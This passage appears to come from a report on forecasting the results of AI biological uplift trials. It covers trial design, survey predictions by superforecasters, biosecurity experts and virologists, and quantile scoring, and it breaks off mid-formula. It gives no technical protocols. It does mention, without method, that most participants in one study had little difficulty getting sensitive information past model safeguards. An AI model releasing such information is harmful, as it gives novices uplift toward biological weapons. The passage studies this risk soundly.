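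Two of their other recommendations matter to question writers, but they have conflicting effects. The first is to use tasks so hard that almost nobody in the comparison group succeeds, because otherwise AI has little room to help. Active Site's core tasks were that hard, and the trial had too few successes to detect a modest effect. The second is to divide tasks into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one. This would help forecasters more, because question writers can ask about each segment separately, with success rates well away from zero.

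Zhang and colleagues produced the clearest positive result. Their headline figure is 4.16 times as accurate, but the interval around it, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, and 4.16 is itself consistent with an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a factor of roughly 3.5. A forecaster who predicted that increase could be judged wrong if the headline figure were used, despite matching the percentages.

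The study changed while it was running, as Active Site's did. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through, although only 11 percent of participants used it. The researchers also stopped collecting answers to one set of problems early because participants had found the problems online. Neither change would have prevented a forecasting question about the overall average from being settled, but a question about that set might have needed a rule for early stopping.

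A good question would have been "On how many of the eight sets of problems will novices with LLMs score higher?" The answer is seven. The exception was a long virology exercise, on which the internet group averaged 0.58 and the LLM group 0.53. Everyone doing that exercise had received the key scientific paper, so the LLM was less useful. On a test of practical virology problems, for which nobody received such a paper, the internet group averaged 0.05 and the LLM group 0.28.

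Forecasters could also be asked whether novices with LLMs would beat experts. The novices did so on three of the four sets with expert scores, but they had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The forecasting question has to state both groups' time limits, or forecasters will assume they were equal.

A last example from the same study concerns safeguards. According to the abstract, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models. In the body of the paper, that figure is the share who gave no indication of difficulty. Some of them may have had difficulty without mentioning it, so the figure could not fairly be used to settle a question about what participants would report.

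### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic runs uplift trials for its own models and publishes results in system cards. Zhang and colleagues note that its trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a weapon, and that this contributed to stricter precautions for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two more trials, one on written virology protocols and one on scenarios for a biological catastrophe.

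Biologists with PhDs did significantly better with AI in Anthropic's 2026 trials, earning 64 percent of the available marks against 37 percent with the internet alone. *Section 2*, a set of published notes on the card, also reports critical failures in the virology trial. Protocols averaged 4.3 of them with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and 5.6 with the still earlier Opus 4.5, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

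People with the newer of the two Opus models therefore made more critical errors than people with the older one. This could be due to chance differences between small groups or a real difference between the models. Either way, a forecaster who assumed that every release improves on the last would have been wrong about one of the two steps between models. Comparing models also shows only how fast assistance is improving, because measuring uplift requires a group without AI.

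The outcome in the catastrophe trial was whether graders judged any plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They judged none to be both. "Uplifted" here seems to describe a grader's opinion of a single plan, whereas in a randomized trial uplift would be a difference between groups. Forecasters asked about this outcome would be predicting the graders' judgments, so they would need to see the grading guide.

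*The Rice Blast Experiment Buried in Fable 5's Safety Report* (2026) describes a still smaller experiment that accompanied Claude Fable 5 in June. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using LLMs. One group specialized in plant disease and the other did not. Everyone had AI, so the experiment could show the benefit of specialist knowledge but could not measure how much AI helped the specialists.

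Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9, 2026, so the Mythos Preview results are already several releases old. This pace helps forecasters because a company that repeats a trial with the same tasks and grading guide supplies a new question every few months. "How many critical failures will the average protocol contain in the next virology trial?" is a better question than "Will Anthropic conclude that its next model is dangerous?" because Anthropic can change what counts as dangerous. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons and a section on what the company redacts.

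### Gains on paper and in the laboratory

The studies seem to contradict one another. Those that tested written plans in 2024 found null results. With 2025 models, one study found a large gain on computer-based tasks, and another found a null result in the laboratory. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which compares the two later studies, argues that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

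The laboratory trial's small size is at most part of the reason it did not find what the computer study found. From a starting accuracy of 5 percent, the interval in Zhang and colleagues' study corresponds to novices being about 2.4 to 5.3 times as accurate with LLMs. For a typical laboratory task, Hong and colleagues estimate a ratio between 0.74 and 2.62. These ranges barely overlap, so the effect on laboratory work was very probably smaller, although the participants and the scoring also differed.

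The difference between the written studies of 2024 and the later ones is harder to interpret, because too much changed at once. The models improved, the safeguards differed, and the experts in 2024 graded plans while Zhang and colleagues mostly scored answers against a key. Zhang and colleagues also collected many answers from some of their participants, which makes an average more precise. LLMs probably did become more useful, but the sequence "null, null, positive" doesn't show that they first became useful in 2025. OpenAI's experts had already gained nearly a point out of ten, and a bigger study might have found that gain significant.

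*From Protocol to Pipette* points out that a novice could design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out, but none of these studies tested that combination. A forecaster would have little basis for deciding whether to expect the large effect seen at the computer or the small one seen at the bench. The question would also have to count the novice and the laboratory as a single participant, since either could cause a failure.

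### Graders, insiders and missing results

Instruments measured most outcomes in the Active Site trial. In a study of written plans, the outcome is an expert's opinion, and some experts grade more leniently than others. Leniency raises both groups' scores, so forecasting the gap between them is safer than forecasting either score. This is the one situation in which asking forecasters for each group's score can mislead, because they may have to guess how strict the graders are.

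The gap between groups can be trusted only if graders don't know which plans involved AI, and hiding the labels may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with LLMs ran about 38 words longer and contained step-by-step lists more often. A grader who notices these differences can guess the group and may let that affect the score. Grading against a checklist of specific errors, agreed beforehand, leaves less room for this than grading on overall impression. A developer's staff or contractors also have a conflict of interest when they grade its own model, since a high score may oblige the company to add costly safeguards. Outsiders who see only summary scores cannot regrade the plans, even if they read the results closely, as Mowshowitz (2026) did in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long commentary published two days after the release.

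Insiders can compromise a forecasting exercise even if they don't know who is in which arm. In the Active Site trial, only two coordinators on the study staff knew the assignments. That was enough to protect the trial, but the assessors measured samples from both arms and could have counted how many participants were succeeding overall. Anyone who knew that only nine of 153 had completed all three core tasks would also know that neither arm's rate could be above 12 percent. A blinded staff member could therefore have predicted both rates better than most forecasters without inside information, while knowing nothing about the effect of AI.

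Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, in August 2025, the trial's last month. By then staff had seen weeks of results, and participants knew how their own work was going. The surest way to keep inside knowledge out of the forecasts is to collect them before the first session. If that isn't possible, organizers can bar staff, participants and advisers from forecasting, and ask everyone else to declare what they have heard. Excluding advisers matters because they came from many organizations. Hong and colleagues thank people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with the design and operations. Knowing the design also helps a forecaster, but this is legitimate if every forecaster receives the same description.

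Some uplift results are never published. Meta reportedly ran a novice uplift trial for Llama 4 Maverick, a model released in 2025, and mentioned it in the model's documentation without giving the results. A question about the size of that uplift would have to be voided. Because companies choose what to publish, the questions lost this way are not a random sample.

Suppose that 40 percent of all uplift trials find a clear gain. If developers publish 90 percent of those and half of the others, 55 percent of published trials will show a gain. Journals' preference for positive results contributes to this kind of bias. A company might prefer to publish null results, because a gain suggests that its product is dangerous. If it publishes half of the gains and 90 percent of the rest, the share falls to 27 percent. A forecaster who correctly predicted 40 percent for all trials would, judged against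 the published ones, seem too low in the first case and too high in the second.

Voiding the questions whose results go unpublished doesn't fix this, because the questions that remain are a biased selection. A separate question about whether the results will be published at least records how strongly forecasters suspect they won't be. A better solution is for the developer to commit to a publication date before the trial starts, or to give the results to an outside body that can settle the questions even if the full report stays private.

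## What superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted

Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting through surveys and tournaments, in the last month of the trial. Active Site wanted predictions of the results and an advance record of how different results would change people's estimates of the risk of an outbreak. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered a follow-up survey.

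### How the survey worked

Parry and colleagues asked each person what percentage of novices in each arm would complete all three core tasks. The survey had 12 questions whose answers could later be checked against known outcomes, but they report group medians only for these two, one for each arm.

The forecasters gave ranges as well as single numbers, though Parry and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, where they explain that they scored "quantile forecasts". In such a forecast, someone might give a 25 percent chance that the success rate is below 10 percent, a 50 percent chance that it is below 20 percent, and a 75 percent chance that it is below 35 percent. Parry and colleagues do not say which quantiles they asked for, and they describe the predictions only by their medians. Readers therefore can't tell whether a virologist who answered 40 percent thought 5 percent was quite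 possible or almost out of the question.

The survey is undated, but other documents help narrow down when it took place. By February 19, 2026, METR had reported that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates, so the follow-up had probably taken place by then and the original survey by about mid-November. The last laboratory session was on August 22, so some or all of the forecasts may have been made after the laboratory work ended. They still count as forecasts, provided that the forecasters had not heard how the participants did.

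Parry and colleagues do not say how they recruited respondents, how many people declined, whether they paid respondents or rewarded accuracy, or whether they excluded people who had advised on the trial. Payment could affect the comparison between groups. Superforecasters are used to having their answers scored and may take care even without a reward, while a busy virologist without one may write down the first plausible number. Inside knowledge of the trial probably did not affect the results much, since it would have lowered forecasts and the experts' forecasts were high.

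Parry and colleagues describe the trial but do not reproduce what they told the forecasters about it, which is the most important omission. Forecasters who knew that participants had 156 hours, minimal instructions and an inventory that included irrelevant materials would have had good reason to give lower estimates than forecasters who knew only that novices would spend eight weeks in a laboratory. The forecasters may also have based their estimates on the original standard for virus production, which the researchers lowered after the last session.

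The Forecasting Research Institute gave more detail about its participants in an earlier survey on AI and epidemics, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The experts in that survey included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The institute may have recruited differently for the trial survey. In the earlier survey, 59 percent of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, which suggests that the two kinds of expert overlap. Parry and colleagues do not explain how they classified virologists who work on biosecurity.

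### The predictions

The table gives each group's median forecast, the success rates the trial's designers had assumed, and the rates observed in the trial. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| | Internet arm | LLM arm | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8.2% | 16.2% | 8.0 | 1.98 |
| Biosecurity experts (30) | about 10–20% | about 20–40% | not known | not known |
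| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% | 10.0 | 1.33 |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% | 15.0 | 2.25 |
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.15 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

Parry and colleagues say only that the biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The narrower ranges in the table are inferred from the medians they give for combined groups, since the median of two pooled groups lies between the groups' own medians. For the internet arm, the superforecasters and biosecurity experts together had a median of 10 percent. The superforecasters' own median was lower, so the biosecurity experts' was at least 10 percent. The biosecurity experts and virologists together had a median of 20 percent, and the virologists' own median was higher, so the biosecurity experts' was at most 20 percent. The same reasoning gives a range of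 20 to 40 percent for the LLM arm.

Active Site writes that the result surprised many experts, who had predicted a larger effect from LLMs. Superforecasters also overestimated the success rate in the LLM arm, with a median forecast about three times the actual rate. Chance in the trial itself does not explain this gap, because 4 successes among 77 people give a standard 95 percent interval of about 2 to 13 percent for the true rate, which excludes even the superforecasters' median of 16.2 percent. For the internet arm, the interval is about 3 to 14 percent, which includes the superforecasters' median and the overall median but not the virologists' median.

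The groups disagreed mainly about what novices could do without AI. The virologists' median was 22 points above the superforecasters' for the internet arm and 24 points above it for the LLM arm, so nearly all of the gap in the LLM arm was already there in the internet arm. This fits METR's remark that novices' ability had been a major point of disagreement. People who argued about the danger of chatbots may often have been arguing, without noticing it, about what novices can do without them.

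The virologists' forecasts of novices' success rates were the furthest off in both arms, but they were closer than the superforecasters on how much LLMs would help in relative terms. Their forecasts implied that LLMs would multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double. The researchers' pooled estimate for the core tasks, made after the trial, was 1.32. The close match is partly luck, and a ratio of two group medians is not a forecast that any individual made. The two groups were almost equally wrong about the percentage-point difference between the arms.

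### The designers' forecast

Active Site's researchers had also made an implicit forecast before the trial began, when they chose its sample size. They used a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a trial needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. This required assuming a success rate for each arm. Hong and colleagues assumed 18.8 and 40.4 percent, and concluded that about 75 people per arm would give a 90 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

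Assumptions like these do not always reflect what researchers expect. Researchers sometimes choose the smallest effect that would matter, or one large enough to make the trial affordable. Hong and colleagues based theirs on pilot simulations and built them up from separate rates for each task, so they can fairly be read as a forecast.

The step from single tasks to all three depends on whether the same people tend to succeed at everything. Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production. If *p* and *q* are the success rates for two tasks and ρ is the correlation, the chance of succeeding at both is

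*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

The estimate for the internet arm starts from assumed success rates of 53 percent for cell culture and 42 percent for virus production. With success at the two tasks correlated, the chance of completing both is 32.1 percent. Multiplying this by 58.5 percent for cloning, which is treated as independent of the other two, gives 18.8 percent for all three. The same calculation for the LLM arm gives 39.4 percent, a percentage point below the published figure. If all three tasks were independent, the internet arm's rate would have been 13 percent.

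Success on the three tasks was more strongly correlated than the designers had assumed. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could produce virus, and those who produced virus were also more likely to succeed at cloning, which raised the number who completed all three tasks. Underestimating this correlation partly cancelled the designers' error on the individual tasks, so that error was larger than their error on the joint outcome suggests.

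Cell culture was the exception. The designers expected success rates of 53 percent without LLMs and 58 percent with them, and the trial found 55 and 69 percent. They underestimated success with LLMs by 11 points but the baseline by only two. Yet Hong and colleagues write in the paper's discussion that baseline success in cell culture was much higher than anticipated. Perhaps they were thinking of the common belief that the task requires a mentor, rather than their own forecast.

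The biosecurity experts and virologists together had median predictions of 20 and 40 percent, close to the designers' assumptions of 18.8 and 40.4 percent. One possible reason is that Active Site had consulted experts about how hard the tasks would be, and those experts held similar views to the ones in the survey. Another is that the briefing included the planning figures and some respondents stayed close to them. People outside the project would need to see the briefing to tell whether the experts' predictions were independent of the designers' assumptions.

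The survey came too late to influence the sample size, but researchers who collect forecasts before recruiting can use them to check whether a trial is large enough. By the usual approximation, a trial needs about 115 people per arm to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference between the overall medians, 12 and 27 percent. The superforecasters' medians imply about 280 per arm, and the virologists' about 385, because a 10-point gap is hard to detect when the baseline is 30 percent. A trial with 75 people per arm was too small on any of these forecasts.

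### Did the superforecasters beat the experts?

Parry and colleagues state in their summary that superforecasters were more accurate than either group of experts. The medians support that, but the statistical tests in their footnotes are much weaker:

| Comparison | Arm | Medians | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists and everyone else | LLM | 40% and 20% | 0.065 |
| Virologists and everyone else | Internet | 30% and 10% | 0.179 |
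| Superforecasters and all experts | LLM | 16.2% and 40% | 0.239 |
| Superforecasters and all experts | Internet | 8.2% and 20% | 0.727 |

None of the four comparisons is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The one that singles out the virologists comes closest, but if the four tests were independent, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one P value that low by luck. The comparison between superforecasters and all experts, which matters most for the headline claim, is far from significant in both arms.

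In the last row, one median is more than twice the other (20 percent against 8.2 percent), yet the test found no significant difference. Parry and colleagues used a t-test, which compares averages rather than medians. If they ran an ordinary two-sided test on the percentages, a P value of 0.727 means that the two groups' averages were within about four points of each other, however scattered the individual answers were. Some superforecasters probably gave very high numbers, which raise an average but hardly move a median. So the typical superforecaster gave a better forecast for the internet arm than the typical expert did, but the superforecasters' average was at best slightly better than the experts' and may have been worse.

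A non-significant test does not prove that the groups forecast equally well, especially with so few people. With 17 virologists, the standard 95 percent interval for the median of all similar virologists spans the middle nine answers, from the fifth-lowest to the fifth-highest. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for answers this varied, the averages for virologists and everyone else would have had to differ by about 19 points for the survey to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

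Parry and colleagues also used the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on who happened to be in the sample. A computer draws 30 answers at random from the 30 superforecasters' answers, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some people's answers may appear two or three times and others not at all. It does the same for the other two groups, calculates the three new medians, checks whether their order has changed, and repeats the whole procedure many times. In more than 75 percent of the repetitions, the superforecasters had the lowest median, the biosecurity experts came next and the virologists had the highest, as in the real data.

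*Forecasting the Results of AI Biological Uplift Studies Before They Are Known* concludes that the ordering of the three groups is robust, which is generous given that it held in 75 percent of bootstrap resamples. The bootstrap draws only on the original answers, so it tends to reproduce their order even if luck produced it. If two groups differed by one standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, the bootstrap would keep them in the same order about 84 percent of the time, yet chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 32 percent of the time. Keeping three groups in order is harder than keeping two, so 75 percent is more impressive than it would be for a single pair, but it is still well below the 95 percent that researchers usually ask for. Some of the changes in order may also have been between biosecurity experts and virologists,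 which would not count against the superforecasters.

A ranking of individuals gives stronger evidence of a difference between the groups than any test in the table. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on all 12 questions, and the 15 most accurate were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the expected numbers would be about six superforecasters and three virologists. The chance of seeing ten or more superforecasters would be about one in sixty, and the chance of seeing no virologists would be about the same. However, Parry and colleagues admit that the cut-off at 15 is arbitrary and that they tried others. The score also rewards well-chosen ranges, which superforecasters have more practice in giving.

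Superforecasters did better on this trial, but the ranking is not enough to explain why. All the answers depend on how one group of novices performed in one laboratory in one summer. The novices performed poorly, so anyone inclined to give low numbers did well on many questions. Superforecasters may have judged the difficulty of the work correctly, or they may simply tend to give low figures when asked about dramatic outcomes. Had 40 percent of the LLM arm succeeded, the virologists' median would have been exactly right, and commentators might have praised hands-on experience.

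Parry and colleagues suggest that skill in forecasting may be more useful than subject knowledge for predicting trials, but add that "we cannot draw definitive conclusions from a single, somewhat noisy result". In a larger comparison in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters might still have an advantage on laboratory trials, since the tournament's questions covered much else. A trial in which many novices succeed would be a good test of that, because superforecasters who were merely in the habit of giving low numbers would then be inaccurate.

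## Scoring the predictions and what they show about calibration

Parry and colleagues ranked the forecasters with the s-score, a formula for scoring both ranges and single numbers. A single number can be scored by its distance from the result. Ranges are harder to compare, because one forecaster may give a wide range that contains the result while another gives a narrow range that just misses it. The s-score uses the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, to combine the penalties for width and for missing the result.

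### The quantile loss

A forecaster's 25 percent quantile is the number they give the result a 25 percent chance of falling below. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, give the loss for one quantile as

*S*(*q*, *x*) = α · max(*x* − *q*, 0) + (1 − α) · max(*q* − *x*, 0).

Here α is the level of the quantile (0.25 for the 25 percent quantile), *q* is the forecaster's number for that quantile and *x* is the result. If *x* is above *q*, the loss is α times the distance between them, and if *x* is below *q*, the loss is (1 − α) times that distance. Lower losses are better. Most of these researchers work at the Forecasting Research Institute, so Parry and colleagues very probably used the same version.

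Because the weights are unequal, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the quantiles they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster raises their 25 percent quantile by one point. If the result is below the quantile, the extra point adds 0.75 to the penalty, and if the result is above it, the extra point subtracts 0.25. These changes balance on average only if a higher result is three times as likely as a lower one, which is what a 25 percent quantile means. Any other number has a worse expected score. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, call the s-score "strictly proper", the technical term for a rule with this property.

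*Evaluating Quantile Assessments* (Jose and Winkler, 2009) showed that scoring rules made for probabilities do not reward honest forecasts when applied to quantiles. A squared penalty, for example, works well for probabilities, but a forecaster asked for quantiles could minimize the expected penalty by giving their expected value for every quantile, and the forecast would no longer show a range.

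The table shows three invented forecasts for the LLM arm, each with a median of 20 percent. Each loss is the average over the three quantiles.

| Quantiles given (25, 50 and 75 percent) | Loss if 5.2% succeed | Loss if 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 17, 20, 23 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| 10, 20, 35 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| 5, 20, 45 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

The narrow range scores much better if 20 percent succeed and somewhat worse if 5.2 percent do. The three losses in the 5.2 percent column are close together because most of each loss comes from how far the whole forecast is from the result.

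Caution affects the score more when forecasters must give extreme quantiles. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked for five quantiles, from 5 to 95 percent, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. Under that format, a forecaster whose 5 percent quantile for the LLM arm was 15 would have lost 0.95 × 9.8, or 9.3 points, on that quantile. A forecaster whose 95 percent quantile was 80, which is much further from the result, would have lost only 3.7 points on it. So when almost everyone expects too much, as they did here, the score depends heavily on whether they allowed for a very poor result.

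### The loss on each group's median

For a median, α is 0.5 and the loss is half the distance between the median and the result. The virologists' median for the LLM arm was 40 percent and the result was 5.2 percent, so the loss is 0.5 × 34.8, or 17.4. The biosecurity experts' losses are ranges because their exact medians are unpublished. The last row shows an invented forecaster who answers zero to both questions.

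| Forecast | Internet arm | LLM arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Biosecurity experts | 1.7–6.7 | 7.4–17.4 | 4.6–12.1 |
| Virologists | 11.7 | 17.4 | 14.6 |
| All forecasters | 2.7 | 10.9 | 6.8 |
| Trial designers | 6.1 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| Zero for both arms | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The invented forecaster scores better than every real group by predicting zero. Zero was still not a wise forecast, since a few novices in each arm succeeded, but it was easy to score well on this trial by guessing low. Success rates cannot go below zero, so when the result is about 5 percent, a forecast can be at most about 5 points too low but as much as 95 points too high.

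The superforecasters' 0.8 in the internet arm is about as good as a score can be. Even someone who knew that exactly 6.6 percent of all such novices would succeed should have expected to lose about 1.1 points, because chance moves the rate in a group of 76 up or down. Differences of about a point between forecasters therefore don't show that one was better, but the virologists' 11.7 is too far from the superforecasters' score to be explained this way.

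Another weakness is that the loss is based on errors in percentage points rather than multiples. In the internet arm, a forecast of 1 percent, which is too low by a factor of more than six, has a loss of 2.8. A forecast of 12 percent, which is too high by a factor of less than two, has nearly the same loss, 2.7. Estimates of catastrophic risk multiply several rates together, so for them the first error is much worse. Jose and Winkler discuss versions of their rules that transform the numbers first. Taking logarithms would penalize the 1 percent forecast properly, but it would also give a forecast of zero an infinite loss.

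Losses from different papers may not be directly comparable, because some formulas include an extra factor. The function *quantile_score* in the programming language R, for example, multiplies the loss by two. This would change the superforecasters' 0.8 to 1.6, which is the distance between their median and the result. Doubling every loss doesn't change the order of the forecasters.

These figures score each group's median forecast. The t-tests suggest that some superforecasters gave very high numbers for the internet arm, and those people lost much more than 0.8. Measuring how well a typical member did would require scoring each member's forecast.

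### Ranking people on 12 questions

A forecaster's s-score on one question is their average loss over the quantiles they gave. To rank people, Parry and colleagues combined the scores from 12 questions, but they don't explain how. The method matters because each score is in the units of its question. If one question asked for a percentage and another for a number of days, a simple average would treat an error of 20 days as equal to an error of 20 percentage points. Even if every answer was a percentage, the questions with the widest spread of answers would dominate the average.

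One common remedy is to convert scores to ranks within each question before averaging them, as Karvetski and colleagues did. Another is to divide each error by the amount the quantity has varied in the past, as Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues did in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*. This works for something like a fuel price, but no earlier trial of this size existed, so nobody could have calculated how much such results had varied, and ranks would have been the natural choice.

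The 15 people with the best combined scores included a third of the superforecasters, a sixth of the biosecurity experts and none of the virologists. Such a ranking reflects skill only to the extent that the same people would do well again. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 1,147 people, who answered sets of six questions on varied topics. For quantile forecasts, the correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the last was 0.58. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that just under half of the top fifth in one survey would also be in the top fifth in the other. With 12 questions in each survey, the share should be about three in five.

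Twelve varied questions can identify good forecasters reasonably well, but the trial's 12 questions were all about one experiment. Its scores could therefore be highly consistent from question to question, which normally suggests real skill, even if the top forecasters shared only low expectations of beginners.

*The forecasting proficiency test*, in the newsletter Telling the Future, sets a much higher standard. Its author, who took part in the project that first identified superforecasters, says it takes about 100 different questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. That project asked for probabilities of events, and Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy on probability questions was much less stable, with a correlation of 0.26 between surveys. Fewer than 100 quantile questions might therefore be enough, but they would still have to be about different things.

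Some experts may also have scored lower because they were unfamiliar with the format. Some of Zhu and colleagues' respondents entered their five quantiles in reverse order, and others entered numbers that rose and then fell, apparently because they thought the boxes were for probabilities. This mistake is easy to make on questions about success rates, because the answers are also percentages. A virologist who entered 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10, meaning that the middle outcome was the most likely, would appear to have a median forecast of 40 percent. A survey form can prevent this by rejecting quantiles that decrease, but Parry and colleagues do not say whether theirs did.

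A separate measure of forecasting skill would help explain the ranking. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test on which the top fifth of people were about as accurate as known superforecasters. Merkle and colleagues shorten such testing by using each person's results so far to choose their next cognitive test. If organizers gave a test like this to everyone in the next survey, they could see whether virologists with high scores also predicted the trial well. If they did, that would suggest that the virologists as a group lacked forecasting skill. If even the high scorers expected far too much uplift, something about laboratory experience itself would be the more likely explanation.

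### Levels, gaps and ratios

This report's author calculated the next three checks from the published figures, and neither Parry and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues report them. The checks cover whether chance could explain the errors, whether the trial rules out the predicted uplift, and which group's uplift predictions were closest to the result.

For the first check, the table gives the chance that a trial of this size would find as few successes as this one did if a group's median forecasts were the true success rates for all such novices.

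| Medians treated as the true rates | Internet arm: 5 or fewer of 76 | LLM arm: 4 or fewer of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (8.2% and 16.2%) | 40% | 0.3% |
| All forecasters (12% and 27%) | 9% | about one in a million |
| Virologists (30% and 40%) | about one in two million | about two in a trillion |

These figures are consistent with each arm's confidence interval. Chance could explain the overall median's error in the internet arm, but it could not explain any group's error in the LLM arm.

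The "one in a million" calculation treats 27 percent as certain, but for a forecaster it is the middle of a range, so the figure is not the chance that forecasters gave to this result. If a forecaster's 25, 50 and 75 percent quantiles were 15, 27 and 42, and their uncertainty followed a beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown rates, they would have given about an 8 percent chance to four or fewer successes. The result would have surprised them, but people see many equally surprising things in a year. The forecaster may therefore have judged their own uncertainty well even though their median was badly wrong.

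The second check compares the predicted gap between the arms with the trial's result. Across all forecasters, the median predictions for the two arms were 27 and 12 percent, a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial's 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points, so the predicted gain is more than twice the largest gain in the interval. The superforecasters' 8 points and the virologists' 10 are also outside it. Expressed as a ratio, however, the overall forecast is 2.25, which is within the pooled interval for the core tasks (0.69 to 2.35).

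These answers are compatible because a ratio does not depend on the starting level. If 5 percent of novices could do the work with the internet alone, a ratio of 2.25 would mean that about 11 percent could do it with LLMs, a gain of about 6 percentage points, which the trial does not rule out.

The forecast ratio is only barely compatible with the trial's result. If the uncertainty in the pooled estimate is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 3 percent chance that the true ratio is above 2.25, and about an 8 percent chance that it is above the superforecasters' 1.98. The trial therefore does not rule out a doubling, but a doubling now looks unlikely.

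The starting level also affects how one should read the errors in the LLM arm. Parry and colleagues present the forecast of 27 percent, against an actual 5 percent, as an overestimate of how much LLMs would improve performance. Part of that error has nothing to do with LLMs, since people who expect too much of novices with the internet will also expect too much of novices with the internet and a chatbot. Subtracting the error in the internet arm leaves the error in the predicted gap:

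| Forecast | Error in LLM arm (points) | Error in internet arm | Error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 11.0 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| All forecasters | 21.8 | 5.4 | 16.4 |
| Virologists | 34.8 | 23.4 | 11.4 |

Two-thirds of the virologists' error in the LLM arm was already present in the internet arm. The s-score counts that shared error twice, once in each arm, so their very poor scores mostly reflect one wrong belief about beginners. The superforecasters had almost no error in the internet arm, and nearly all of their error in the LLM arm was about what LLMs would add.

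The third check compares the predicted ratios with the trial's pooled estimate of 1.32. The virologists' ratio of 1.33 almost matches it, and is also the closest prediction to the raw ratio of 0.79. This is only a slight reason to take their view of chatbots seriously, because the interval around the pooled estimate is wide enough to contain the superforecasters' ratio too.

A high baseline also limits the ratio a forecaster can predict. Because the success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, someone who expects 30 percent to succeed without LLMs cannot predict a ratio above 3.3, while someone who expects 8.2 percent could predict one as high as 12. Comparing odds instead of rates removes this ceiling. The virologists' medians imply that LLMs multiply the odds of success by 1.56, and the superforecasters' medians imply 2.16. At the baseline the trial observed, the pooled estimate corresponds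 to about 1.35. The virologists are still closer to the pooled estimate than the superforecasters, but they no longer match it almost perfectly.

All these ratios also have a flaw that only the individual forecasts could repair: a ratio of medians is not a median of ratios. Consider three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Internet arm | LLM arm | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 15% | 1.25 | 3 |
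| B | 20% | 27% | 1.35 | 7 |
| C | 5% | 30% | 6.00 | 25 |
| Median of each column | 12% | 27% | 1.35 | 7 |

The medians for the two arms are 12 and 27 percent, the same as in the real survey, and their ratio is 2.25. But the median of the three people's own ratios is 1.35, and two of the three expected only modest help from LLMs. Similarly, the medians are 15 points apart, but the median individual gap is 7 points. With other combinations of answers, the median individual ratio and gap would be larger than those calculated from the medians. The published medians therefore cannot show whether a typical forecaster expected success rates to double, or whether the virologists individually expected less uplift than the superforecasters did.

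### Why one trial cannot show calibration

Forecasters can check the calibration of their quantiles by counting how often results fall below each one. If a forecaster is well calibrated, then over many questions about a quarter of results fall below their 25 percent quantiles, half below their medians and three-quarters below their 75 percent quantiles. A forecaster is overconfident if results usually fall outside the range between their 25 and 75 percent quantiles.

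Both of the trial's headline results fell below the overall medians, but this is not evidence of poor calibration. If the two questions were unrelated, a perfectly calibrated group would see this one time in four, and it would happen more often here because the arms have so much in common.

The twelve questions are a weaker test than twelve independent questions would be, because they all concern the same novices and failure at one task could prevent success at another. A forecaster who overestimated the novices' ability or the length of their working day would have guessed too high on almost every question.

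A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ, the questions carry about as much information about a forecaster's average error as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

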